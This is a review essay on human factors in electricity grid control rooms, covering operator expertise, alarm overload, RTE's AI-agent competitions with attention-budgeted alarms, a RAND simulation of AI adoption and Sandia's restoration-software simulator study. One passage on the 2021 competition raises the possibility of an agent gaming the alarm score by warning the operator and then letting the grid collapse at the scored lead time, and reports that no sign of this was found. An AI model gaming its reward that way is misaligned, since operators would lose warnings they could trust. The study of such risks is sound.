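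Transmission operators also depend on each other's reports. Guttromson, Schur and colleagues (2007), in *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Grid Operations*, concluded that much of the information operators request from one another by telephone is predictable and could be shown on displays. But they argued that operators with complete data would still need to call, because a display of the grid's present state doesn't show what a neighbouring operator is about to do.

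These studies cannot establish how automation changes operators. In a flyer about the Vermont project, Sandia National Laboratories (2014) listed diminished critical thinking among the effects of automation that researchers already knew about. By then the researchers had studied about 20 operators in five control rooms, but had run no experiment that could show such an effect. In *Situation Awareness and Automation in the Electric Grid Control Room*, Adams, Cole and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the Vermont interviews that situation awareness matters greatly to successful operation, and that how growing automation affects it is poorly understood.

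### What experts recognise

Two operators can draw different information from the same display. In *Defining Expertise in the Electric Grid Control Room*, Adams and Hannigan (2016) asked 13 operators with two months to 37 years of experience, three managers and a human-resources executive at Green Mountain Power what marks an expert. On average, respondents said it takes about seven to nine years in the control room to become one. They said experts stay calm, take in large amounts of data, handle several tasks at once and can write switching orders on the spot in an emergency.

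When asked how comfortable operators would be sketching part of the network, interviewees said that top-grade operators would find it easy and third-grade operators could not do it. Third-grade operators also take longer to understand the same SCADA data, so a warning that gives an expert enough time may reach a novice too late. Detailed knowledge of one grid does not transfer to another control room.

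The interviewees described the people they consider experts, and the researchers did not measure performance. Burnham's *To Err is Human* (2016) reports preliminary results from Sandia's later simulator tests, in which the most expert operator was the slowest.

Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, tried to explain how experts reach a decision quickly. They adapted a theory in which experienced people recognise a situation and seldom compare options. An operator picks up cues, such as a falling voltage, and matches them to a pattern she knows. She builds a story that accounts for the cues, recalls an action that has worked before and imagines its effects. If a cue contradicts the story, she has to revise it, which takes time.

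In one example, operators are reconnecting two parts of a grid after a blackout. The voltages on either side of a breaker are too far apart to close it, so one operator asks another to raise the output of a generator that supports voltage. The voltage on the side that needs help doesn't change, although the screen shows the breakers between it and the generator as closed. Someone checks and finds that one of them is open and that a faulty switch has been sending the wrong signal. An operator then remembers that a long line connected at only one end raises the voltage there. The operators disconnect one such line from the side with the higher voltage and connect it to the other side, which brings the voltages closer together.

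Greitzer and Podmore pointed out that the useful idea comes up late in the conversation, at step 82, and suggested that software could prompt operators with such ideas. This is a good suggestion because the operators' main difficulty was seeing what their measurements meant. But Greitzer and Podmore wrote the script themselves, so their analysis shows that the theory can describe a plausible conversation but is weak evidence of how real operators think. Their remark that novices tend to close a breaker and see what happens, while experts prefer to look further, comes from personal experience with simulators.

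### Asking operators during training

Trainers can check what operators understand during a simulated event. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), a set of slides from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes training at four utilities. The trainer periodically asked what had changed on the grid, what state it was in and which problems took priority, and what would happen later in the day. These questions cover the three parts of situation awareness. The trainer rated the answers from 1 to 5.

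The researchers also sorted what the operators said in discussion. Much of it fitted the three parts, but operators also talked about operating limits, their strategy and what might upset it. One said that shedding load would stabilise the grid at first but that generation also had to increase. Fallon concluded that situation awareness did not cover all of the operators' thinking, because they moved quickly from what was happening to what they should do. That supports giving operators possible remedies along with the warning, though it does not show that they would choose better with them.

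PNNL's next step is to record which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with the best sequence. The slides define two scores:

content accuracy = matching displays / (matching + extra + missing displays)

order accuracy = most matching displays opened in the right order / matching displays

Suppose the best sequence is alarms, generation, network diagram and voltages, and an operator opens alarms, network diagram, generation and the weather forecast. Three displays match, one is extra and one is missing, so her content accuracy is 3/5, or 0.6. At most two of the three matching displays are in the right order, so her order accuracy is 0.67. Scores like these measure what operators do rather than what they say they do, but they depend on who wrote the best sequence. Here she would lose points for checking the weather, which the Vermont operators regarded as a normal cue.

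### Where operators go wrong

The information an operator needs also depends on the mistakes she is likely to make. In *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain*, Adams, Murchison and Hendrickson used the Vermont material to distinguish errors in planned and unplanned switching. In planned switching, the operator follows a procedure, and the main risk is carrying out a step incorrectly. In unplanned switching, she can also misjudge the cause of the outage, or understand the cause but choose the wrong response. A clear checklist helps with planned switching, but she needs evidence about the fault to diagnose an outage. They proposed estimating how often each error occurs using methods from nuclear power that adjust standard error rates for stress, experience and available time, but they had not yet produced any rates for the grid.

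Medema, Mohon and colleagues continued this work at Idaho and Sandia National Laboratories in *Human Reliability Analysis Regarding Electric Power Grid Reliability and Resiliency* (2023). They interviewed operators from a variety of grid companies about their experience, their understanding of the grid and what could be improved. PNNL researchers surveyed 20 control-room operators about inexperience, workload and fatigue for *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses* (2023). The researchers suspected that many new tools had failed to catch on because designers did not understand why operators make errors. Interviews and surveys can reveal the conditions in which operators think they are likely to make errors, but they miss errors that nobody noticed.

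### Too many alarms

Operators in several of these studies complained about alarms. One of Svensson's respondents wrote that the system gives many events the same priority, so operators do not know which to react to. Fallon found that rotating between desks makes the problem worse, and suggested consistent wording and a help file for each alarm. Between 2014 and 2016 the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, held two workshops, ran two surveys and visited three sites. Bhatt, Patel and colleagues reported in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (2017) that alarms were becoming more numerous and more complex.

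Figures from grid control rooms are less precise. Operators at one US distribution company deal with thousands of alarms each day, many of which require no action. Under the textbook definition given in a talk at a 2018 NERC conference, an alarm indicates an abnormal condition that requires a response, so those that require no action are not alarms.

For other industries, Hexagon's *Taming the Wild Alarm System, Part 4* cites long-established guidelines of 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most one operator can manage. Hexagon sells industrial software, and the guidelines concern a typical industrial process, so they are only a rough comparison. Still, 3,000 alarms a day would mean one every 29 seconds, or one every minute and a half for each of three desks. Averages also hide surges. A storm can set off hundreds of alarms in a short time, just when operators most need to pick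 out the few that matter.

### Information needs by time horizon

| Time horizon | What the operator needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | Several forecasts side by side, and remedies that work in more than one of them | Think-aloud sessions and designs (Koster and colleagues) |
| Hours ahead | The congestion each plan leaves, its cost and risk, and an alert when the plan stops working | Think-aloud sessions and designs (Koster and colleagues) |
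| Before automatic balancing runs | The quality of forecasts and other input data | Interviews and questionnaire (Svensson) |
| Minutes after a transmission failure | What failed, how urgent it is, remedies prepared earlier and a quick check on current data | Think-aloud sessions and designs (Koster and colleagues) |
| Minutes to hours into a distribution outage | The fault's place and cause, other routes for the power, customers affected, crews and weather | Observation and interviews (Burnham and colleagues) |
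| At any time | Which alarm to deal with first, and what it means | Questionnaire and training (Svensson; Fallon) |

Most of the table is based on what operators told researchers. People find it hard to describe skills they have practised for years, and the incidents they remember best are not typical. An operator may also ask for information that would not improve her decisions. To test whether it would, researchers would have to give it to some operators, withhold it from others, and compare the results. In a small sample, a habit of one control room can look like a general fact about operators. Interviews also cannot establish how many warnings an operator can take in before she starts to ignore them.

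## AI agents that warn a simulated operator

Before 2021, RTE, the French transmission company, had held several competitions for AI agents called "Learning to run a power network". An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a simulated grid, chooses an action and observes the result. The winning agents kept the grid running in more scenarios each time, but they still failed in some. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, concluded that nobody would deploy such an agent on its own, and that RTE should aim for an assistant that communicates with operators. The 2021 competition therefore also required agents to warn an operator when they were likely to fail. The organisers assumed a limit on how many warnings an operator can take in.

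Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) describe the competition and its results in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. They tested AI agents and some simpler rule-based programs, but no operator took part.

### The grid, the agent and the opponent

The competition had 100 participants. Their agents ran about a third of a standard test grid, with renewables supplying up to 20% of the energy. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasted one simulated week, divided into 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the agent received the flow on each line, the power produced and consumed at each point, and how long each disconnected line had been out. These data were complete, unlike those in a real control room.

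The agent could then act or do nothing. It could cheaply disconnect or reconnect a line, or change which lines at a substation connect to one another, which gave it more than 70,000 possible switching actions. It could also use redispatch and curtailment, which cost money. The agent could reconfigure only one substation per step, and it had to wait 15 minutes before using the same piece of equipment again. It could first try an action in a simulator, as an operator would, but it could not know how demand or the weather would change or what the opponent would do next.

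The opponent was another program that disconnected power lines. About once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one line for two to eight hours. It chose from ten lines and picked heavily loaded ones up to four times as often as the others. *Opponent Modeling*, part of the documentation for Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competition, relates this design to the N−1 rule.

If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected, which could start a cascade. The agent failed and the scenario ended if any customers lost power. An agent's final score was based 70% on the cost of running the grid and 30% on its alarms.

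### The attention budget and the alarm score

To send an alarm, the agent had to specify which of three areas of the grid the trouble would come from. Each alarm reduced the attention budget, the number that represented the operator, by 1. The budget recovered by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3, and had to be at least 1 for the agent to send an alarm.

Suppose an agent with a full budget sends alarms at 08:00, 08:05 and 08:10 about an overload that it then clears by itself. The agent needs 16 hours to regain one alarm, so it cannot send another until just after midnight. If the opponent cuts a line at 20:00 and the grid collapses at 20:40, the agent fails without warning the operator, even if it predicted the collapse.

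An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues reasoned that with 10 minutes or less an operator cannot study the problem, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. They set the best lead time at 35 minutes. For a valid alarm,

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − lead time) / 25)²]

and an alarm that named the wrong area earned two-thirds of this. A scenario that the agent survived scored 100, with or without alarms. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200. If an agent sent several valid alarms before the same failure, the best one counted.

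An alarm 45 minutes ahead, for example, misses the best time by 10 minutes. Ten divided by 25 is 0.4, and 0.4 squared is 0.16, so the alarm scores 84 points if it names the right area and 56 if it does not.

| Lead time (minutes) | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | −200 | −200 |
| 45 | 84 | 56 |
| 40 | 96 | 64 |
| 35 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 64 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 36 | 24 |
| 10 or less | −200 | −200 |

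Marot and colleagues printed a linear formula in both their 2021 preprint and the published paper. It would give only 40 points for the wrong area at 45 minutes, but their results table shows 56, which matches the squared form. The simulator's code, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, also squares the distance from the best time, though it halves the score for a wrong area.

Because the score dropped steeply at 10 minutes, alarms sent at the same step could score very differently. In one February scenario, the two best agents both sent their alarm at step 20. One grid collapsed at step 22, 10 minutes after the alarm, which scored −200. The other grid lasted one step longer, and its alarm earned 24 points.

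### What the two best agents did

The best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each ran the grid to the end of the week in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Each failed in the other eight, seven of which were the same for both agents. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its failures and SupremaciaChina before four.

Their alarms were much more accurate about when a failure would happen than where. By the scores in the table, only one of the nine valid alarms had the right area, and Xd_silly raised it 35 minutes before a failure in June. Picking one of the three areas at random each time would have been right about three times. Some of the other eight alarms may have listed several areas, and RTE's code gives no credit for location in that case.

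The two programs used different methods to decide when to warn the operator. Xd_silly used a neural network to predict how actions would affect line flows, searched for combinations of up to four actions, and raised an alarm only if no sequence seemed able to clear the overload. SupremaciaChina relied more on rules. It chose from a database of effective actions without planning ahead, and its alarm rules checked for overloads and missing lines. A learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate added a few points to its validation score.

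SupremaciaChina was quicker to raise an alarm than Xd_silly and ran short of budget more often. Its budget was below 1 for 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly. In one January scenario, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the collapse, too early to count. Xd_silly kept the same scenario going until 95 minutes before the end of the week and had enough budget left to send an alarm 20 minutes before the collapse.

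Xd_silly sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day and SupremaciaChina 0.78, about half of what the budget allowed. Because failures were rare, this was still many alarms per failure. Over roughly 132 simulated days, Xd_silly's rate works out to about 83 alarms, or about 17 for every failure it gave valid notice of. For SupremaciaChina the ratio is more than 25 to one. The other alarms were not necessarily mistakes, since an agent may have been in real trouble and then found a way out, but they would still have interrupted an operator's work many times for nothing. Apart from the budget, the score did not include a penalty for these interruptions.

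The alarm score also rewarded agents simply for surviving. An agent that survived 16 scenarios and never sent an alarm would score 0, because the 100 points for each of those scenarios would be canceled out by the −200 for each of the eight it failed. One that survived 20 without sending an alarm would score 50, close to the winning score of 51.94. The top five agents ranked in the same order on alarm score and operating cost. Marot and colleagues took the best agents' strong results on both scores as support for their framework, but this support is weak because the scores overlap.

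They were more cautious about the agents themselves, which they judged not yet trustworthy enough. They also checked whether any agent had learned to warn the operator and then let the grid collapse 35 minutes later, which would earn the full alarm score. They saw no sign of this in the failures they examined.

### Why better agents are harder to fit with alarms

Marot and colleagues then tested two simple alarm rules, each attached to two agents. One agent did nothing, and the other, which they called an expert agent, simulated many possible actions and took corrective ones. Neither reached the end of any of the 24 scenarios, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

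The basic rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave successful alarms in 14 scenarios with the do-nothing agent but in only 10 with the expert agent. When nobody acts, a missing line plus an overload almost always ends in collapse. The expert agent often cleared the overload, so the rule used its budget on problems that went away. The expert agent's remaining failures also had more complicated causes, which a simple rule could not detect.

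Many alarms had failed because the grid collapsed soon after the opponent cut a line. An overloaded line lasts only about 15 minutes, so a program that waits for the overload has almost no time to send a valid alarm. The improved rule simulated the loss of each line the opponent might cut, and sent an alarm if the predicted overload exceeded a threshold and there had been no recent alarm. Successful alarms rose from 14 to 21 with the do-nothing agent, but only from 10 to 13 with the expert agent.

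An alarm has to be judged together with the agent that sends it, because the share of failures with a warning does not reflect how often the agent fails. The do-nothing agent warned of 21 of its 24 failures and Xd_silly of only five of its eight, but the do-nothing agent left the operator with three times as many emergencies. As the agent improves, an overload becomes a weaker predictor of failure, and the alarm has to predict the limits of the agent's own skill. Marot and colleagues expected a learned alarm to do this better than rules, but they did not test one on the expert agent.

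### What the simulated operator leaves out

Alarms in the competition had no effect on the grid because nobody received them, investigated the problem or took over. The results show how well programs can predict their own failures under one scoring rule, but not whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice would prevent a collapse.

The designers chose the 35 minutes and said that they might adjust it. They did not measure how much time operators need, and the results depend heavily on it. Between them, the two agents gave no valid alarm for seven failures. In six of those, the best alarm came exactly 10 minutes ahead, just too late. If operators could manage with 10 minutes, Xd_silly would have warned them of all eight failures and SupremaciaChina of seven. If they needed 25, the totals would fall to four and two. Ten minutes might be enough for an operator who only has to open a breaker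 she already has in mind, but probably not for one who has not been following the situation.

The budget is also an assumption. Marot and colleagues based their design on a theory in which trust grows after a relevant warning and falls after an irrelevant one, but the competition's budget recovers at the same speed after either. Nor does it depend on whether the operator is on a quiet night shift or in the middle of a storm. Real operators already receive many alarms from other systems, and none of these drew on the budget.

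### Alerts about lines that have not failed yet

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_wcci_2022_scores* suggests that the next competition, in 2022, dropped the alarm from its scoring, although RTE kept the 2021 version open for new entries. RTE brought warnings back in 2023 with a new design. An agent now had to name particular lines whose loss it could not handle, rather than warn that it was about to fail somewhere in an area. The judging period was the hour after the opponent cut a line.

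RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these points each time the opponent cuts a line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Grid fails within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had sent an alert for that line | −1 | +2 |
| Agent had not | +1 | −10 |

These points imply how likely failure must be before an agent should send an alert. If p is the chance that the agent fails after losing the line, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p, so the alert is better when p is above one in seven. An agent that maximizes its points will send alerts about many lines whose loss it would probably survive. That is sensible if a missed blackout is much worse than a wasted warning, but the designers again chose how much worse. The code contains no attention budget, and an alert about a line that the opponent never cuts loses no points.

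The 2023 alert fits the way operators already think about N−1 and can reach them before anything has gone wrong, but there is no longer a rule on lead time. The code checks only whether the alert was in force when the opponent attacked, so an alert sent just before the attack scores as much as one that has been in force for half an hour. Lead time would matter to an operator who wanted to use the alert to start a gas turbine.

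Alerts decided the 2023 competition. Operation counted for 60% of the score, alerts for 25% and the use of renewable energy for 15% (RTE, 2023). Artelys reported in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its winning agent scored 61.13 on alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The runner-up did slightly better on operation and clearly better on renewables, but finished less than one point behind overall. Artelys said the most important remaining problem was probably the design of the interface with operators.

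Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, trained separate models to predict an agent's failure from the state of the grid. They used about 40,000 failures collected by running three agents on the 2022 competition grid. The models predicted whether the agent would survive or fail in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best model chose correctly among these four outcomes 82% of the time, and 87% of the time when it only had to tell failure from survival. More than half of the do-nothing agent's failures involved disconnected lines, which were much less typical of the agents that switched substations. A warning model trained on one agent may therefore work badly for another.

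The 87% accuracy was measured on data in which half of the cases were failures. Failures are rare on a working grid, so the model would raise many false alarms there. Suppose that it correctly classifies 87% of the moments that lead to collapse and 87% of those that don't, and that one heavily loaded moment in 50 leads to collapse. Out of 1,000 such moments, it would catch about 17 of the 20 that lead to collapse and raise false alarms for about 127 of the other 980, so about seven in eight warnings would be false. The model also predicts at most 25 minutes ahead, less than the 35 minutes that the 2021 designers thought best.

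Since then, researchers have worked more on what agents can do than on when they should interrupt. The AI4REALNET research project reuses the 2023 grid, and *grid2op scenario*, which describes the project's test environments, includes a version that gives the agent altered, noisy observations. That version would be useful for studying alarms, since an agent that misreads the grid may also misjudge its own chances of success. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports tests of a language-model agent on 39 simulated grid failures. The agent diagnoses each failure and tries out repairs, but the design has no alarm and no limit on an operator's attention.

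### Recommendations in under three seconds

An agent can also work in approval mode, proposing several actions for the operator to choose from. The Vienna company enliteAI won the 2022 competition with an agent that combines learned switching with an optimiser for redispatch. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant built from this agent. The program monitors the grid and starts searching for actions when it predicts that a line will exceed its limit. It ranks the best actions and displays them with their predicted effects, including whether the grid could then survive another failure. The operator can test the candidates in a simulator, and the program carries out the one she confirms.

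The program makes its recommendations in less than three seconds. In the earlier example of an operator with 11 minutes of work on an overload, such a tool would shorten only the search for a remedy. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested the agent only in simulation, so they did not measure how long operators need for the other steps.

Those simulations covered about 245 days with congestion and included no opponent. The operator can set how strongly the agent favors switching over redispatch. At the middle setting, the agent used about a fifth as much redispatch as a redispatch-only plan and left slightly less congestion. With switching alone, it left about 5% of the original congestion, far more than any plan that included redispatch.

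Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested plans against wrong forecasts. They took plans that used only switching and changed the wind output, for instance raising it 25% in the east of the grid and lowering it 25% in the west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made the overload much worse than doing nothing would have. They suggested adding this check to the assistant. It seems necessary, because an operator who sees a ranked list within three seconds has little reason to suspect the top entry unless the display also shows how it would perform under a different forecast.

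### When some companies have AI and others do not

All these competitions put one agent in charge of the whole grid. On a real grid, many companies make decisions at once, and some will adopt AI before others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated such a mixture in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In this paper, "operators" means power generators, which decide how much to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much consumption to take on for groups of customers. It does not refer to control-room staff.

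Generators in the model want low costs, and aggregators want the benefits of consumption. Both lose heavily when total supply and demand do not match. One company at a time gets a turn to change its level, unless a communication fault has cut it off. It picks at random, but with better options more likely:

chance of an option = exp(T × its payoff) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all options

where a larger T makes the best option more likely. If three options have values of T × payoff equal to 5, 4 and 0, the company picks them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. It therefore makes a bad choice about once in 200 turns.

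Tapia and colleagues gave companies with AI one advantage at a time. In the version that mattered, a company with AI could choose from every possible level, while a company without it could choose only levels close to its current one. They let 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies of each type have AI, and ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 turns per run. They measured social welfare, the sum of all payoffs minus the penalty for mismatch.

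With one AI company of each type, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum. With three, it rose faster and stayed near it. With six or more, it rose faster still, but in a growing number of runs it then fell to a much lower level. A company with a wide range of options occasionally made a very bad choice, and the others could not make up for it in their next turns, or made further mistakes. A company limited to small steps could only make small mistakes. The other three advantages (more frequent turns, fewer communication faults and a stronger tendency to pick the best option) did not cause such falls.

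In the model, companies without AI only have fewer options. They cannot be confused, although RAND's summary for general readers said that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves. The researchers had started from an existing model in which every company could choose any level. They could not fully reproduce its original results, and their copy already fell to the low level in many runs before they introduced any AI. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the danger of large, occasionally careless moves than about AI, since a company with conventional software could make such moves too.

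Limiting the AI companies to small steps, like the other companies, stabilized welfare, but welfare settled about 60 times further below its maximum than with one or three unrestricted AI companies of each type.

Tapia and colleagues recommended that people oversee AI or use it only where its mistakes can do little damage. Their model does not test oversight. Its only central body picks whose turn it is and passes messages, and the model includes no overloaded lines or cascades. On a real grid, an operator who saw supply and demand drifting apart could order several plants to change their output together. The researchers thought this might bring the system back from the low level.

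## Simulator experiments on automatic power restoration

In the later part of its IGRID project, after the interviews in Vermont, Sandia National Laboratories tested restoration software with real operators, whereas RTE's competitions had represented the operator with a number. Burnham and colleagues call the operator study the first empirical study aimed at the risks automation poses to a grid that people still run. It examined how distribution operators make decisions during unplanned outages. The software was conventional automation, not AI.

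### The software and who tested it

The study centred on smart reclosers, breakers that operators can control remotely and that can also work with the restoration software, FLISR. Oracle supplied the simulator. The current version of Oracle's FLISR tries to restore as many customers as possible in the fewest switching steps without breaching voltage or flow limits, according to the company's *Using the FLISR Report Tab in Event Details*.

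Oracle's software offers two of the four modes of authority, approval and automatic. In approval mode, according to *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode*, the operator inspects the plan, accepts or adjusts it, and then carries out each step herself or lets the software run them all. In automatic mode, according to *Executing FLISR in Automatic Mode*, the software chooses a plan by rules and runs it without her. She can only view the plan while it runs. The IGRID experiment tested only plans that the operator could accept or reject, so it is not evidence about automatic mode.

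Oracle loaded a model of Green Mountain Power's network into its training simulator. The Vermont company did not yet use this software, so its operators first had to learn it in training sessions. According to a 2016 presentation by Burnham, Green Mountain Power wanted more confidence in the technology and a better idea of its return on investment, and Oracle wanted to measure the benefits and expand its market share.

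### Five simulated outages

The researchers based the scenarios on the company's outage history, and former operators checked them. The researchers planned to pair scenarios of similar difficulty, with a FLISR plan available in only one of each pair, but the final five scenarios did not form complete pairs.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Events | Ideal switching steps | Target time for full recovery | FLISR plan |
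|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | 2 | 4 | 38 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | High | 1 | 3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | No |
| 4 | Medium | 1 | 8 | 5 hours 30 minutes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | 1 | 5 | 1 hour 22 minutes | Yes |
| 6 | Low | 1 | 7 | 26 minutes | No |

Six operators took part between 28 June and 1 July 2016. They were nearly three-quarters of those available after two others had done a pilot test. Each worked alone in a private room and went through the scenarios in random order. A retired expert from the company described the weather, the season and the available crews, then played the field crews and other callers from a script. He told the operators to restore power as safely and efficiently as possible. The researchers could speed up the parts that did not depend on the operator, such as a crew's drive to the fault, to fit in more scenarios.

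The researchers timed conversations with stopwatches, recorded the screen and took the times of switching actions from the software. Afterwards they asked each operator to explain their decisions. A session ended when all customers had power again, even if the network was not back in its normal layout, so the results cannot be fairly compared with the target times in the table.

According to Burnham's presentation, the researchers expected experts to restore power faster and make fewer errors than non-experts, and everyone to be faster with automation. They expected faster restoration to reduce customer-minutes of interruption. In complex outages, however, they expected operators who depended on FLISR to lose situation awareness and make more errors.

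### Restoration times

Burnham and colleagues discarded three of the 30 sessions. In one, the person running it had not followed the script. Another ended before all customers had power, and in the third, FLISR offered a plan although it should have been off. They show the remaining times only in charts, so the results are clearest as rankings.

Scenario 4 took longest on average and had the most variable times. Scenarios 3 and 6, which had no FLISR plan, took similar times, as did scenarios 1 and 5, which had one. The researchers found no strong indication that FLISR shortened restoration.

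| Operator | Expertise | Knowledge of this part of the grid | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low | Among the two fastest, but only three valid sessions |
| 2 | Low | Low | Faster than average in every scenario, despite some confusion with the software |
| 3 | High | High | Slower than average in every scenario, and slowest at finding the way around the software |
| 4 | Low | Low | Similar median time to operators 3 and 5; best at using the software, but sometimes so quick as to make mistakes |
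| 5 | High | Low | Similar median time to operators 3 and 4; most customer-minutes in scenario 4 |
| 6 | Low | Low | Struggled with the software at times; restored customers in steps in scenario 4 |

Operator 3, the only expert familiar with this part of the grid, was the most deliberate and made sure to understand every FLISR suggestion. This could reflect an expert's caution or slowness with a new program, and the interviews did not establish which. With six operators, any given one would be the most deliberate about one time in six by chance alone.

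Perhaps the most useful result is that, in most cases, operators looked at the FLISR plan, did not accept it, and used it as a guide for switching by hand. In the interviews, most said they liked the automation and saw it as the future, but expected trust to be a problem. The researchers had set up approval mode, but the operators mostly used it as advisory mode. A grid company that estimates the benefit of FLISR from the software's switching speed would therefore overestimate that benefit, at least at first.

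### Scenario 4 step by step

Scenario 4 began with one event, and its ideal solution had eight switching steps. Burnham and colleagues calculated customer-minutes of interruption only for this scenario.

Many of the operators disagreed with one part of the FLISR plan. Some also sent crews to work switches that they could have operated remotely. Operators 3 and 4 restored most customers in three switching sequences in quick succession, which the researchers took as a sign that they trusted the plan. Operator 3 took much longer to get to that point. Operator 1 rerouted power through the reclosers by remote control. Operator 6 spoke to the field crews before restoring each block of customers, yet finished at almost the same time as operator 1.

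Two operators can take the same time to restore all customers but differ in total customer-minutes of interruption. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers and each operator needs an hour to restore them all. If one restores 800 after 10 minutes and the last 200 after 60, the total is 20,000 customer-minutes. If the other restores 200 every 12 minutes, the total is 36,000. In the experiment, operator 3 had the longest restoration time, but operator 5 had the most customer-minutes of interruption. For the other operators, longer times went with more customer-minutes.

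Operator 6's calls may still have been worthwhile, because re-energising a broken line can injure someone and customer-minutes don't measure that risk. A simulator with scripted crew replies is also unlikely to show how often such calls prevent accidents.

### A wrong plan by accident

In one session, the software offered a switching plan from a different scenario, for a location unrelated to the outage. The operator followed it, took several minutes to notice the mistake, reversed the changes and then began to work on the real fault. This was apparently one of the discarded sessions, in which operator 1, an expert, worked on scenario 6 and FLISR should have been off.

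Wickens and colleagues said the nuclear simulator study had missed this kind of failure, in which the automation itself gives bad advice. The case is also relevant to the earlier calculation, which put the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action at 0.7, because here the operator caught the mistake only after the switching. One case is not enough to estimate that chance, but the researchers could have learned more by planting wrong plans in several scenarios.

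### Claims that go beyond the data

Burnham and colleagues repeatedly call their work preliminary, and they say the sample was too small for much statistical analysis. But some of their conclusions are much stronger than the data support.

They conclude that under stressful conditions "the human operating in manual mode always outperforms the automation". The experiment could not show this, because the software never restored power on its own. No outage appeared both with and without a FLISR plan, so any difference between the two conditions could come from the outages themselves. Scenarios 5 and 6 are the closest match, since both are low difficulty and only one has a plan, but their target recovery times are 82 and 26 minutes. The only high-difficulty scenario had no plan.

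Another conclusion is that experts perform worse with automation because they distrust it. Operator 3, an expert, fits this but was also slower than average in the scenarios without FLISR. Operator 1, also an expert, was one of the two fastest.

The researchers also inferred that situation awareness had probably dropped, because many operators seemed to be racing to finish. Some opened and closed switches to find the fault, much as Greitzer and Podmore said novices tend to do. According to Burnham's slides, operators also made decisions on screen before speaking to the crew. But the researchers describe no direct test of awareness, such as pausing the simulator to ask operators what state the network was in. Operators may also hurry more in an exercise than they would with a real crew beside the line.

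The researchers also concluded, from the company's records of 14,776 outages between August 2014 and October 2015, that experts always do better with automation, while novices do better with it only outside peak hours. They compared customer-hours of interruption on lines with and without automated equipment. When no expert was on duty, outages between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. averaged 133 customer-hours on automated lines and 70 on other lines. At other times, the averages were 29 and 125. With an expert on duty throughout, outages on automated lines caused fewer customer-hours of interruption at all hours.

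These apparently large differences are hard to interpret because the records did not show whether the automation was switched on during any given outage, only a handful of lines had it, and the statistical method could not test the individual comparisons. The "partly covered by an expert" category also reflects outage length to some extent, because an outage that outlasts a shift is more likely to fall into it. Outages in this category averaged about five hours, compared with less than two when an expert was present throughout or not at all.

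### Measuring automation from control-system logs

The project also needed to measure how automated a control room is at a given moment. In older methods, an analyst lists every task, gives each a weight and calculates the machine's share of the total weight. *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid* (Haass, Warrender et al., 2015) replaced the weights with a count of events in the logs of the SCADA control system.

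They interviewed operators and engineers to find the words in the logs that mark an action by a person or by a machine. "Operator control", for example, marks a command from the operator, while a device that changes state by itself produces a different entry. A program then builds one timeline of all actions and another of machine actions only. It averages each over a moving window of 10 minutes and divides one by the other:

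level of automation = machine actions in the window / all actions in the window

A breaker trip, three automatic alarms and one operator command make five actions. Machines took four of them, so the level of automation is 0.8. The logs did not record how long each action took, so Haass and colleagues counted each as five minutes.

They applied this to 31 days of logs from a distribution company in the north-eastern United States. The level stayed high and steady from day 4 to day 9. Then a snowstorm hit, and the level began to swing between high and low as machines isolated faults and operators worked to restore service. In the recloser failure described earlier, the first response was entirely automatic. The level fell to zero at each of the operator's two remote switching commands and rose again as the new network layout set off automatic alarms.

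The operator chose the remedy both times, yet the alarms that followed made the restoration look mostly automatic. This is a weakness of the measure, which gives an alarm and a switching command equal weight. An alarm might need no response, while a switching command might restore power to a town. The logs also did not record who selected an action, which matters most for authority. In such logs, a plan that an operator approved with one click could look much like one that the software ran by itself.

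Haass and colleagues wanted to measure automation separately for the four kinds of work that Parasuraman and colleagues had described, and proposed treating the four values as a vector. If a system scores 0.6 for analysis, 0.8 for carrying out actions and zero for the rest, the vector's direction shows where the automation is concentrated. But a system that scores 0.3 and 0.4 for the same two kinds of work has a vector with the same direction, so a company would also have to compare the vectors' lengths. In practice, the logs covered only two of the four kinds.

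They suggested that long periods at a high level might leave operators distracted or complacent, and that long periods at a low level might justify more automation. The concern about complacency comes from research in other fields. The measure can identify hours when an operator has had little to do, but researchers would still have to test whether her attention had slipped.

### Restoration as a game

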